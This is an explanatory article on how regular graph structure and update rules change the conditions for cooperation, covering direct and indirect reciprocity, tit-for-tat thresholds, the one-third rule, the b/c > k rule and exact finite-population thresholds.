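# Direct and indirect reciprocity on regular graphs: how network structure changes the conditions for cooperation

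## The donation game, reciprocity and regular graphs

Direct and indirect reciprocity can each sustain costly help among individuals who are not kin. In direct reciprocity, people help those who have helped them. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others, or pass on a favour to somebody new. Researchers study both with evolutionary game theory, which treats behaviours as strategies that spread when they earn higher payoffs than their rivals. Most of the classic results assume a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But people deal mostly with the same few others, and the simplest model of that is a regular graph, a network in which every individual has exactly k neighbours. Whether help can evolve then depends on k as well as on the cost and benefit of helping.

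### The game

In the donation game a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. If c is 1 and b is 3, the player choosing the row earns:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 (b − c) | −1 (−c) |
| **Defect** | 3 (b) | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, because defecting avoids the cost. Two strangers who meet once and care only about their own payoff will therefore both defect and get 0, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. McAvoy and Hauert (2015) note in *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. The donation game is thus a simple kind of prisoner's dilemma.

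Evolution leads to the same outcome without anybody reasoning about it. If payoffs count as fitness, successful strategies leave more offspring or attract more imitators. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, calculates the average payoffs in a well-mixed population of N individuals, i of them cooperators. A cooperator gets b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c and a defector gets bi/(N − 1). With 50 cooperators among 101 people and the payoffs above, cooperators average 0.47 and defectors 1.5. Cooperators therefore become rarer, and the average payoff of the whole population, (b − c)i/N, falls from 2 when everyone cooperates towards 0.

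### Three routes back to the helper

Cooperation needs some way to direct help preferentially to those who give it. In *The evolution of reciprocal altruism*, Trivers (1971) modelled how selection can work against cheats who take favours and never return them, and applied the idea to cleaning symbioses, the warning cries of birds, and people. Two neighbours who feed each other's cats during the holidays practise direct reciprocity. In the game-theoretic version, the same two players repeat the donation game. After each round they play another with probability w, so they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. The standard reciprocating strategy is tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the partner's last move.

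Help can also be returned indirectly, through reputation. A colleague known for covering other people's shifts easily finds cover when she falls ill, even from people she has never covered for. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and this kind of indirect reciprocity to money, with reputation as the currency. Reputation makes help possible between people who may never meet again, but it requires people to watch, remember and gossip about how others behave.

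Upstream reciprocity, also called generalized reciprocity or paying it forward, depends on experience rather than reputation. Someone who has just received help then helps a third party. *Network Homophily and the Evolution of the Pay-It-Forward Reciprocity* (2011) gives the example of people who hold a door for whoever comes next. In *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity*, Dubey and Chakraborty (2026) describe the reputation-based kind as "I scratch your back and someone else will scratch mine" and the upstream kind as "You scratch my back and I'll scratch someone else's". Upstream reciprocity looks harder to sustain, because a person who acts on gratitude alone does not check whom she is helping, so defectors receive help as readily as anyone.

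Field evidence also supports reciprocity based on reputation more than the passing on of help received. In a hospitality community whose members post references about one another, *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment* (2016) found that a history of helping others strongly raised the chance that a member's request would be accepted. The amount of help that the person being asked had received in the past had no such effect. *How Does the Effort Spent to Hold a Door Affect Verbal Thanks* (2015) found in its first experiment that people thanked a door holder more often when the holder made more effort, but were no more willing to fill in a survey for someone else. Holding a door may be too small a favour to make people more willing to help others.

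### Regular graphs

Each vertex of the graph holds one individual, who plays the donation game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. A cooperator with i cooperating neighbours earns bi − ck, because it incurs the cost c for each of its k neighbours, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. In the basic models, the same graph also determines who can replace or imitate whom, although *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2010) notes that a different graph can fill this second role.

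Five regular graphs turn up again and again:

| Graph | k | Who the neighbours are | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, or cycle | 2 | one on each side | none |
| Ring lattice, or extended cycle | 4, 6, 8 … | the nearest k/2 on each side | many |
| Square lattice | 4 | up, down, left and right, with opposite edges joined | none |
| Random regular graph | any | a random draw in which everyone gets k | few, if N is large |
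| Complete graph | N − 1 | everybody | every possible one |

The complete graph is equivalent to a well-mixed population, so it serves as the baseline for the other four. The triangles matter because most formulas for regular graphs come from pair approximation, which tracks how often cooperators sit next to cooperators and ignores anything larger than a pair. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, list its assumptions as an infinite population, equal numbers of neighbours and no triangles. A large random regular graph comes close to meeting these assumptions, but a ring lattice does not. Two graphs with the same k can therefore behave differently, and k alone describes some networks better than others.

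### Four update rules on a ring of six

A graph says who plays whom. An update rule says how strategies then spread, and it matters more than one would guess.

Six people sit round a table in the order shown, so Fay also sits next to Ann. Ann, Bea and Cal cooperate, the others defect, and b = 3 and c = 1 as before. Fitness is 0.9 plus a tenth of the payoff.

| | Ann | Bea | Cal | Dan | Eve | Fay |
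|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | defect | defect | defect |
| Payoff | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fitness | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Change can happen only at the two borders, between Cal and Dan and between Fay and Ann. The borders are symmetric, so we can analyze Cal and Dan and double the result.

Under birth-death updating, one individual is chosen to reproduce with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. Cal reproduces with probability 1.0/6.6 and Dan with probability 1.2/6.6. Either one's offspring lands across the border half the time, so Dan is more likely than Cal to place an offspring there.

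Death-birth updating reverses this and gives the cooperators the edge. A random individual dies, and each neighbour's chance of filling the empty place is proportional to its fitness. If Dan dies, Cal competes with Eve and wins with probability 1.0/1.9, or 53%. If Cal dies, Dan competes with Bea and wins with probability 1.2/2.5, or 48%. The 2010 paper on structured populations also interprets the rule as social learning, in which a random person drops her strategy and adopts a neighbour's.

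Imitation updating resembles death-birth updating, except that the chosen individual can keep its own strategy as well as copy a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. When Dan reconsiders, his fitness is 1.2, Cal's is 1.0 and Eve's is 0.9, so he becomes a cooperator with probability 1.0/3.1. When Cal reconsiders, the probability of becoming a defector is 1.2/3.5.

In pairwise comparison, a random individual looks at one random neighbour and copies that neighbour with a probability that rises with the difference in payoff. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, use the formula 1/[1 + exp(−δΔ)], where Δ is the neighbour's payoff minus one's own and δ, here 0.1, measures how strongly payoffs matter. If Dan looks at Cal, he copies Cal with probability 45%, and in the reverse case Cal copies Dan with probability 55%.

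Over one step, counting both borders, the chances come out as follows:

| Update rule | Cooperators gain a seat | Cooperators lose a seat |
|---|---|---|
| Birth-death | 15.2% | 18.2% |
| Death-birth | 17.5% | 16.0% |
| Imitation | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Pairwise comparison | 7.5% | 9.2% |

With the same people, seats and payoffs, cooperators tend to grow in number under death-birth and shrink under the other three rules, because the rules differ in who competes with whom. Under birth-death and pairwise comparison, Cal competes with Dan, who receives Cal's help and helps no one. Under death-birth, Cal competes with Eve, who sits two places away and gets nothing from him. Imitation falls in between, and on a ring cooperators gain under it only if the benefit is larger than the one used here.

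The network's effect on cooperation depends on whether fitness decides a competition among the neighbours of a single site. The names of the update rules are slightly misleading because they suggest that the order of birth and death makes the difference. Birth-death, death-birth and imitation each involve two random choices, and Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that fitness weights the first choice in birth-death and the second in the other two. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (2019) separates order from selection by letting fitness affect survival as well as reproduction. If an individual is chosen at random to reproduce and its less fit neighbours are more likely to die, the condition for cooperators to succeed is the same as under ordinary death-birth updating. The network does not help cooperators if death comes first, is more likely for the less fit, and is followed by a random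 neighbour filling the gap.

### Weak selection and fixation

Fitness in these models is generally 1 − δ + δ × payoff, where δ is the intensity of selection. (Many papers write w for δ, which is easily confused with the w of repeated games.) Weak selection is the limit in which δ approaches zero, so that the game has only a slight effect on reproduction or imitation. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, justify it on the grounds that a single game is only one of many factors in an individual's fitness. Weak selection also makes the mathematics possible, because the local arrangement of strategies settles quickly while the overall share of cooperators hardly changes. One can therefore solve for the local arrangement first and then for the overall share.

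The weak-selection formulas may fail when payoffs matter more. Wang and colleagues show how a square lattice of 10,000 players behaves under death-birth updating. At a selection strength of 0.01, the population drifts almost as if payoffs made no difference, and one strategy soon takes over. At 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexist in a shifting mixture. McAvoy and Hauert likewise found that their simulations of a related dilemma, the snowdrift game, departed from the weak-selection prediction at a selection strength of only 0.1.

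In a finite population without mutation, one strategy must eventually take over. The fixation probability of cooperators, ρC, is the chance that the descendants of a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, replace everyone. ρD is the corresponding chance for a single defector among cooperators. If payoffs have no effect, both probabilities are 1/N, where N is the population size, because every individual is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole later population. Selection favours a mutant strategy when its fixation probability exceeds 1/N. In a population of 100, a cooperator with a 1.1% chance of taking over is therefore favoured, even though its lineage dies out 98.9% of the time.

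### Five standards of success

"Cooperation can evolve" has several sensible meanings, and a strategy may satisfy one without satisfying the next. We can define them all using two quantities. Let G be a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's when both are among cooperators, and let L be a defector's payoff minus a cooperator's when both are among defectors. The conditions below hold for large well-mixed populations, and the middle three also assume weak selection.

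| Standard | Meaning | Condition | Cooperators do better once their share passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionarily stable | rare defectors cannot spread among cooperators | G > 0 | some level below 1 |
| Defector disadvantageous | ρD < 1/N | G > L/2 | some level below 2/3 |
| Risk-dominant | ρC > ρD | G > L | some level below 1/2 |
| Cooperator advantageous | ρC > 1/N | G > 2L | some level below 1/3 |
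| Dominant | cooperators do better at every frequency | G > 0 and L < 0 | 0 |

The conditions get stricter down the list because, as the last column shows, a strategy that is advantageous only when it is already common can resist invasion under much weaker conditions than it needs to invade. Unconditional cooperators in the one-shot donation game meet none of the conditions, because G is −c and L is c. Reciprocators can make G positive because they keep helping one another but soon stop helping a defector among them.

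Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, apply the same five standards to regular graphs by adding to the payoffs a correction that depends on k and the update rule. Stability has a slightly different meaning on a graph, where it requires that a small, suitably arranged fraction of defectors cannot spread, whereas the usual test in a well-mixed population uses a single defector.

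A threshold is the smallest ratio b/c at which a stated standard holds, so a threshold for cooperation is defined only when both the standard and the update rule are specified. For tit-for-tat players with three neighbours each and a continuation probability of one half, Ohtsuki and Nowak calculate a threshold of 1.55 for stability under death-birth updating and 4 for dominance under birth-death updating. The direction of the network's effect can also depend on the standard. Under birth-death updating, a regular graph makes it harder than in a well-mixed population for tit-for-tat to be stable, but easier for a single tit-for-tat player to be advantageous.

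## Thresholds for reciprocity in well-mixed populations

When tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors mix freely, the outcome depends on b/c, on the continuation probability w, and on how common tit-for-tat already is. Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round, for 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector helps once and then stops. Over a whole game, the player choosing the row earns:

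| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | (b − c)/(1 − w) | −c |
| **Always defect** | b | 0 |

With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.5, the four entries are 4, −1, 3 and 0. Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that the table also fits Grim, a strategy that helps until the partner defects once, then never helps again.

Helping in the first round costs a tit-for-tat player c, whoever the partner is. Against a defector she gets nothing back for it. Against another tit-for-tat player it leads to a further w/(1 − w) rounds on average, each worth b − c. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, its players therefore do better than defectors when x(b − c)w/(1 − w) > c, which means that x has to exceed a break-even share:

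x* = c(1 − w)/[w(b − c)]

With the payoffs above, x* is exactly one half. Each standard of success from the previous section sets a limit on the break-even share, such as one half for risk dominance. Setting x* equal to a limit s and solving for the benefit-to-cost ratio gives b/c = 1 + (1 − w)/(ws), and all the thresholds follow:

| Standard | Limit on x* | Threshold for b/c | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
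|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionarily stable | 1 | 1/w | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| Defector disadvantageous | 2/3 | (3 − w)/(2w) | 14.5 | 2.5 | 1.17 |
| Risk-dominant | 1/2 | (2 − w)/w | 19 | 3 | 1.22 |
| Advantageous | 1/3 | (3 − 2w)/w | 28 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Dominant | 0 | none | – | – | – |

The choice of standard matters a good deal in short games but hardly at all in long ones. When a game lasts ten rounds on average (w = 0.9), a benefit one third larger than the cost meets every standard except dominance.

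The first threshold is usually written w > c/b. Ohtsuki and Nowak trace a similar result to Trivers's 1971 paper, which credits it to a personal communication from Bill Hamilton. Taylor and Nowak (*Transforming the Dilemma*, 2007) extend the threshold to any prisoner's dilemma, where w must exceed (T − R)/(T − P). Here T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. In the donation game, T − R = c and T − P = b, so the condition reduces to w > c/b.

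Tit-for-tat cannot dominate defection at any benefit-to-cost ratio, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses c and gets nothing back. Defection is therefore always stable. When the ratio exceeds 1/w, the repeated game is a coordination game, in which whichever strategy is common enough stays common. Repetition can protect existing cooperation, but in a well-mixed population selection works against the first few reciprocators however large the benefit.

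### The one-third rule

A single tit-for-tat player can still be advantageous, meaning that her chance of taking over the population exceeds 1/N. She starts at a disadvantage, but her descendants may by chance grow past the break-even share x*, after which selection favors them. By the one-third rule, she is advantageous if x* is below 1/3.

The number comes from counting how often each stage of the invasion matters. Suppose i players carry the new strategy, and let hᵢ be their average payoff minus that of the residents. Under weak selection, the next change is a loss rather than a gain with odds γᵢ of about 1 − δhᵢ, where δ is the intensity of selection. For a population that changes by one individual at a time, the fixation probability is

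ρ = 1/(1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γ_{N−1})

If δ is small enough, each product is about 1 minus δ times the sum of its h's. The first, h₁, occurs in all N − 1 products, h₂ in N − 2 of them, and the last in only one. Early stages have the most weight because every invasion passes through them and few get much further. Since the weights fall linearly, the weighted average share of mutants is one third. The payoff advantage also changes linearly with the share, so the weighted sum of the h's is positive exactly when mutants have the higher payoff while making up one third of the population.

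The same argument applied to a single defector gives the "defector disadvantageous" threshold. A single defector's chance of taking over falls below 1/N if defectors do worse than tit-for-tat players in a population of one third defectors and two thirds tit-for-tat players.

Small populations are less favourable to reciprocity because individuals cannot play against themselves, which leaves a rare reciprocator with fewer reciprocators to meet. For w = 0.5, the exact benefit-to-cost threshold for tit-for-tat to be advantageous under weak selection is (4N − 5)/(N − 5). This is 4.16 in a population of 100 and 5 in a population of 20, compared with 4 in the large-population limit.

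The rule also depends on the order of the limits. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* explains that selection must become weak before the population becomes large. For example, when w = 0.5, the threshold for b/c is 4, so b/c = 5 satisfies the rule. In a population of 10,000 with these values and δ = 0.00001, a tit-for-tat mutant is about 1.7% more likely to take over than a neutral one. If δ is 0.01, which is still small, the mutant is more than ten thousand times less likely to take over than a neutral one, because selection reliably removes tit-for-tat long before it reaches the break-even share of one quarter.

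*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* notes that in an infinite population, the intensity of selection changes only the speed of evolution. The stability threshold of 1/w therefore holds at any intensity in such a population.

### Reputation in place of repetition

In the simplest model of indirect reciprocity, which Nowak set out in 2006, each pair meets only once. Cooperators help unless they know that the other person is a defector, and they know the other's reputation with probability q. A defector therefore gets help only from cooperators who have not heard about him:

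| | Partner cooperates if reputation allows | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate if reputation allows** | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| **Always defect** | b(1 − q) | 0 |

This table is the tit-for-tat table with every entry multiplied by 1 − w and w then replaced by q. Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number changes none of the comparisons behind the five standards, so every threshold carries over: 1/q for stability, (3 − q)/(2q) for defectors to be disadvantageous, (2 − q)/q for risk dominance and (3 − 2q)/q for cooperators to be advantageous. If people know the reputations of half of those they meet, cooperation is stable when b/c exceeds 2, as it is when a repeated game has an even chance of continuing after each round.

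The thresholds match because w and q both measure how often a cooperator can recognize a defector in time to refuse him. Dividing a game's total payoff by its average length, 1/(1 − w), gives the payoff per round. On average, a fraction 1 − w of rounds are first rounds, when a tit-for-tat player does not yet know what her partner is like. In the remaining fraction w, she knows from experience. The thresholds are the same whether she learned this first-hand or from gossip.

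In *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’*, Ito and Tanimoto (2020) recalculated the payoffs and found that direct and indirect reciprocity have the same payoff table, so both can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. They withdrew their earlier conclusion that only direct reciprocity can do this.

### Mistakes and unconditional helpers

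Both tables describe a contest between two strategies whose players never make mistakes. Mistakes are a problem for tit-for-tat because one accidental defection sets off a long run of retaliation. If the game goes on indefinitely and players make even rare mistakes, two tit-for-tat players eventually spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, and their average payoff per round falls from b − c to (b − c)/2. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving a defection with probability 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. Win-stay, lose-shift is another remedy. It repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Nowak's review describes tit-for-tat as good at starting cooperation among defectors and win-stay, lose-shift as better at maintaining it.

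The simple model does not explain how people get their reputations, and it assumes that anyone known to have a bad reputation is a defector. Whether that is true depends on the assessment rule. If observers judge people only by whether they helped, a discriminator who refuses to help a defector gets a bad reputation, and other discriminators may then refuse to help her. Two cooperators would no longer be sure of earning b − c from each other.

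Unconditional helpers are a subtler threat to cooperation. While everyone cooperates, they earn exactly as much as tit-for-tat players, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. But a defector can exploit them in every round. If a share y of an otherwise tit-for-tat population helps unconditionally, a rare defector earns more than the residents once y exceeds 1 − c/(bw). With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.5, this threshold is one third.

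The population often cycles. Reciprocators replace defectors and gradually become more lenient, defectors exploit the leniency and take over, and defection then persists until enough reciprocators appear together. Meeting the stability threshold 1/w does not prevent this, because the threshold applies only to defectors invading a population made up entirely of tit-for-tat players.

### Evolution with many memory strategies

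Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations to see how much cooperation survives when evolution can choose among all such strategies. Each strategy is a list of probabilities of cooperating, one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, or for each of sixteen outcomes if players remember two rounds. The games are infinitely repeated with a small amount of noise. In every generation, each player plays one randomly chosen partner. She then either switches to a random new strategy, with a probability equal to the mutation rate, or compares her payoff with another player's and may copy that player's strategy.

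Population size made the largest difference. When players remembered two rounds, with a benefit of 1 and a cost of about 0.95, the median level of cooperation was 54% among 100 players, 97% among 1,000 and 99% among 10,000. Populations of 1,000 and 10,000 sustained high cooperation up to a cost of 0.997, a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of about 1.003, but cooperation collapsed at a cost of 0.998.

These ratios are consistent with the two-strategy thresholds, because in an infinitely repeated game w is effectively 1 and all four finite thresholds fall to 1. The simulations also show that an evolving population can reach cooperation at benefit-to-cost ratios close to 1, even though it has to search a large space of strategies and defection remains a stable alternative. Earlier studies had generally found that cooperation needed a much higher ratio, but they typically used small populations and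 rare mutations.

Frequent mutation helps cooperation in two ways. It produces enough reciprocators to invade a population of defectors. With a cost of 0.95, spells of defection lasted around 80,000 generations or more when mutations were rare, but only a few hundred at a mutation rate of about 0.5%. In large populations, mutation also maintains a mixture of reciprocating strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional help. Among 1,000 players, spells of cooperation lasted up to 50,000 generations at the best mutation rate, about two and a half times as long as when mutations were rare. Among 100 players, more mutation only shortened spells of cooperation.

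The result depends on some favourable settings. Selection was moderate to strong, whereas the one-third rule assumes weak selection, and mutation rates as high as 1% per generation are more plausible for people trying out new behaviour than for genes. New strategies also had to be biased towards near-certain responses, such as almost always helping after mutual help. When Nowak drew all the probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, the process became much less effective. Making the games finite made little difference, but they still lasted 1,000 rounds on average.

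### Stable reputation norms under noise

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies exactly which reputation-based norms withstand errors. In its model, random pairs from an infinite population meet as donor and recipient. Each person has a reputation as either good or bad, and everyone agrees on these reputations. A norm consists of an assessment rule and an action rule, which tells a donor whether to help.

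Under indirect reciprocity, the incentive to help depends on the value of a good reputation. Suppose that donors help recipients with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones, and that each new assessment ignores the donor's previous reputation. A reputation then lasts only until its owner next acts as a donor. Since each player is equally likely to be donor or recipient, the owner will be a recipient once, on average, before then. A good reputation is therefore worth the benefit of being helped once, b. Helping a good recipient is worthwhile if b times the resulting increase in the donor's chance of a good reputation exceeds the cost of helping, c.

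Three kinds of error reduce that amount. Observers may assign the opposite reputation to the one the norm prescribes (probability μ), a donor who means to help may fail to (probability e), or observers may mistake a refusal for help (probability ε). Under two well-known norms, Simple Standing and Stern Judging, which differ only in whether helping a bad person makes the donor bad, cooperation is stable if

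b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − ε)]

The threshold is 1.04 when all three error rates are 1%, 1.23 when they are 5%, and 1.54 when they are 10%. The formula has the same form as 1/q, but the reliability of reputations replaces q, the chance of knowing them. Wrong assessments raise the threshold the most, because reputations carry no information when half of assessments are wrong.

Norms under which reputations last longer tolerate more error. Staying is the most robust of the leading eight, a family of norms that are stable whenever b > c if errors are vanishingly rare. A donor who follows Staying keeps her reputation when she meets a bad recipient, so a good reputation is worth more than one benefit. A good reputation is worth less under sixteen other, more lenient norms, which let a bad donor become good even if she refuses to help a good recipient. Having a bad reputation then saves her the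 cost of one act of help, so a good one is worth only b − c, and cooperation is stable only if b > 2c.

Norms with the same stability threshold can differ in how strongly they resist invasion. Simple Standing and Stern Judging share a threshold, yet Stern Judging has done better in many evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this is because players who deviate from Stern Judging lose more. They also acknowledge that public agreement about reputations is a strong idealization, since people who observe different events, or interpret them differently, may disagree about who is good. As with tit-for-tat, universal defection remains stable whatever the error rates, because a good reputation brings no benefit when nobody helps.

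## How a regular graph changes selection when nobody reciprocates

Suppose cooperators help all their neighbours and defectors help none, with no repeated games or reputations. In a well-mixed population, cooperators fail all five standards of success, however large the benefit. On a graph, offspring settle next to their parents and people copy those close to them, so cooperators tend to live beside other cooperators and receive more help than defectors. Whether this extra help makes up for the cost of helping depends on how many neighbours each cooperator helps and who it competes with.

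### How strongly cooperators cluster

Pair approximation describes the population with two numbers: x, the share of cooperators, and q, the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. The two are equal in a large well-mixed population, but q is higher on a graph. Under weak selection q settles quickly, so we can calculate it as if payoffs made no difference.

Under death-birth updating, new pairs of neighbouring cooperators appear when a cooperator's offspring takes the place of a dead defector. The newcomer has at least one cooperating neighbour, its parent. Each of its other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability p, the chance that a defector's neighbour cooperates, so the event adds 1 + (k − 1)p pairs on average. Pairs disappear when a defector's offspring takes the place of a dead cooperator. The parent is then a defector, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates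 with probability q, so the event removes (k − 1)q pairs. Without selection the two events are equally likely, and the number of pairs holds steady when

(k − 1)q = 1 + (k − 1)p

Among k − 1 of its neighbours, then, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator than a defector has. Counting the links between cooperators and defectors from both ends gives another equation, x(1 − q) = (1 − x)p, and solving the two together gives

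q = x + (1 − x)/(k − 1)

In *Evolutionary graph theory*, Ohtsuki, Pacheco and Nowak interpret this in terms of shared ancestry. When everyone has k neighbours, a player and a neighbour share a common ancestor, and so have the same strategy, with probability 1/(k − 1). Otherwise the neighbour is a random member of the population. If 10% of the population cooperates, a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 40% when k = 4, but only about 15% when k = 20.

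### The rule b/c > k

Now let a cooperator and a defector compete for the place of someone who has died. Both had the dead individual as a neighbour, so whatever they received from it cancels out. From the other k − 1 neighbours the cooperator gets b(k − 1)q, and it pays kc. The defector gets b(k − 1)p and pays nothing. One extra cooperating neighbour is worth b, so the cooperator's lead is b − kc, and cooperators spread if

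b/c > k

Suppose each individual has four neighbours and 10% of the population cooperates. Leaving one neighbour aside, a cooperator has on average 1.2 cooperators among its other three neighbours, and a defector has 0.2. If the neighbour left aside is a defector, and a cooperator gives each neighbour a benefit b = 5 at a cost c = 1, the cooperator's average payoff is 2 and the defector's is 1.

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule in 2006 and compared it with Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours helping kin when b/c exceeds one divided by the relatedness of helper and recipient. On a regular graph, 1/k corresponds to relatedness, so fewer neighbours should mean more cooperation. Researchers have since tested this prediction with people.

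To get from the lead to a fixation probability, Ohtsuki and colleagues treat x as drifting at random with a slight push proportional to b − kc. For a single cooperator in a large population, with δ small even compared with 1/N, their solution gives

ρC ≈ 1/N + δ(b − kc)/2

Selection pushes in the same direction whatever the share of cooperators. In a large population, all five standards of success therefore have the same threshold, whereas for tit-for-tat in a well-mixed population the threshold depends on the standard.

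Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule by simulating populations of 100 and 500 individuals, each with up to ten neighbours, at a selection intensity of 0.01. They ran every case a million times. A ratio above k was necessary but not quite sufficient, and the rule fit better with 500 individuals. They also note that an earlier lattice model by van Baalen and Rand implies a slightly different threshold, k²/(k − 1). That model allows empty sites, and its condition covers only whether rare cooperators can start to increase, not whether they take over.

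### When the rival receives the help

Under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison, a cooperator competes with a defector next to it, as on the ring of six. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same amount of help on average. Only the cooperator bears the cost of helping, so its payoff is lower by kc. Increasing b doesn't change this difference because both benefit equally.

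The replicator equations in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* similarly compare a player's expected payoff with that of its neighbours, for games with any number of players. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator's rival is two steps away and receives the cooperator's help only if the two are also neighbours.

Imitation updating adds one more competitor, because the person who reconsiders may keep her own strategy. A defector next to a cooperator has just received help, which makes her less likely to switch. The threshold rises to

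b/c > k + 2

Ohtsuki and colleagues explain the extra 2 by treating imitation as death-birth updating on a graph where everyone is also her own neighbour. A link from a person to herself has both ends at her, so it adds two to her number of connections. On a ring the threshold is 4 under imitation and 2 under death-birth, which is why cooperators in the earlier ring of six, with b/c = 3, increased under death-birth and decreased under imitation.

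### The replicator equation on graphs

Ohtsuki and Nowak extended the calculation from the donation game to any game between two or more strategies. Their starting point is the replicator equation, the standard description of evolution in an infinite well-mixed population, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its own average payoff minus the population's average payoff. They showed that on a regular graph with more than two neighbours each, under weak selection, the same equation holds with altered payoffs. For two strategies the new table is:

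| | Against strategy 1 | Against strategy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | a₁₁ | a₁₂ + H |
| **Strategy 2** | a₂₁ − H | a₂₂ |

Here a₁₂ is the ordinary payoff of strategy 1 against strategy 2, and so on. What one strategy gains from local competition the other loses, and payoffs between players of the same strategy do not change. The size of H depends on the update rule:

| Update rule | H |
|---|---|
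| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | (a₁₁ + a₁₂ − a₂₁ − a₂₂)/(k − 2) |
| Death-birth | [(k + 1)a₁₁ + a₁₂ − a₂₁ − (k + 1)a₂₂]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)] |
| Imitation | [(k + 3)a₁₁ + 3a₁₂ − 3a₂₁ − (k + 3)a₂₂]/[(k + 3)(k − 2)] |

The difference a₁₁ − a₂₂ is how much more strategy 1 earns against itself than strategy 2 earns against itself, which matters because players with the same strategy cluster. The difference a₁₂ − a₂₁ is how much more strategy 1 earns than strategy 2 when the two meet. Birth-death updating weights these differences equally. Death-birth updating weights the first difference k + 1 times as heavily as the second, which helps cooperators because they do well with each other and badly against defectors.

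In the donation game with k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, the altered payoffs are:

| | H | Cooperator against defector | Defector against cooperator | Cooperator's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 0 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Birth-death, pairwise comparison | −1 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Death-birth | 1.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Imitation | 0.71 | −0.29 | 4.29 | −0.29 |

Two cooperators still earn 4 each and two defectors 0, so the lead in the last column is the same whether the opponent cooperates or defects. Cooperators overtake defectors when H exceeds c, which requires b/c > k under death-birth updating and b/c > k + 2 under imitation. Ohtsuki and Nowak leave out a constant that depends on k and changes only the speed of selection, so the lead of −2 under birth-death updating does not mean that cooperators vanish twice as fast as in a well-mixed population.

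In other prisoner's dilemmas, the two strategies can coexist, or the outcome can depend on the starting point. Ohtsuki and Nowak give an example in which mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection pays 1, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 8 while the cooperator gets 0. With three neighbours each and death-birth updating, H is 2. After this adjustment, defectors still do better than cooperators when facing a cooperator, by 6 to 5, but cooperators do better when facing a defector, by 2 to 1, so the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. If the four payoffs are instead 15, 8, 16 and 0, H is 3, and cooperators win if they start above five sevenths of the population, while defectors win if cooperators start below that. The same formula applies to repeated games, using their own payoffs.

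As k grows, H shrinks towards zero and the result approaches that of a well-mixed population. The formulas don't work on a ring, where k − 2 is zero. Ohtsuki and colleagues solved that case separately and found that the fixation conditions from pair approximation hold there too.

### The exact threshold in a finite population

Pair approximation assumes an infinite population, and it is not a proof. Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, supplied one for every finite, connected regular graph. Place n cooperators at random among N individuals with k neighbours each. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, Chen's formula for the chance that cooperators take over can be written as

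n/N + δ × n(N − n)/[2N(N − 1)] × [b(N − 2k) − ck(N − 2)]

The first term is the chance without selection, and the sign of the last bracket decides whether selection raises it. As long as N is greater than 2k, it does so when b/c exceeds

τ = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2)

The threshold is the same whether the population starts with one cooperator or any number of them scattered at random. Taylor and co-authors had already found the same τ for a class of highly symmetrical graphs.

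| Neighbours, k | τ for N = 50 | τ for N = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.09 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 4.57 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 16 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 96 | 21.7 |
| 25 | infinite | 27.7 |
| 30 | −144 | 34.0 |
| 49 | −49 | 60.7 |

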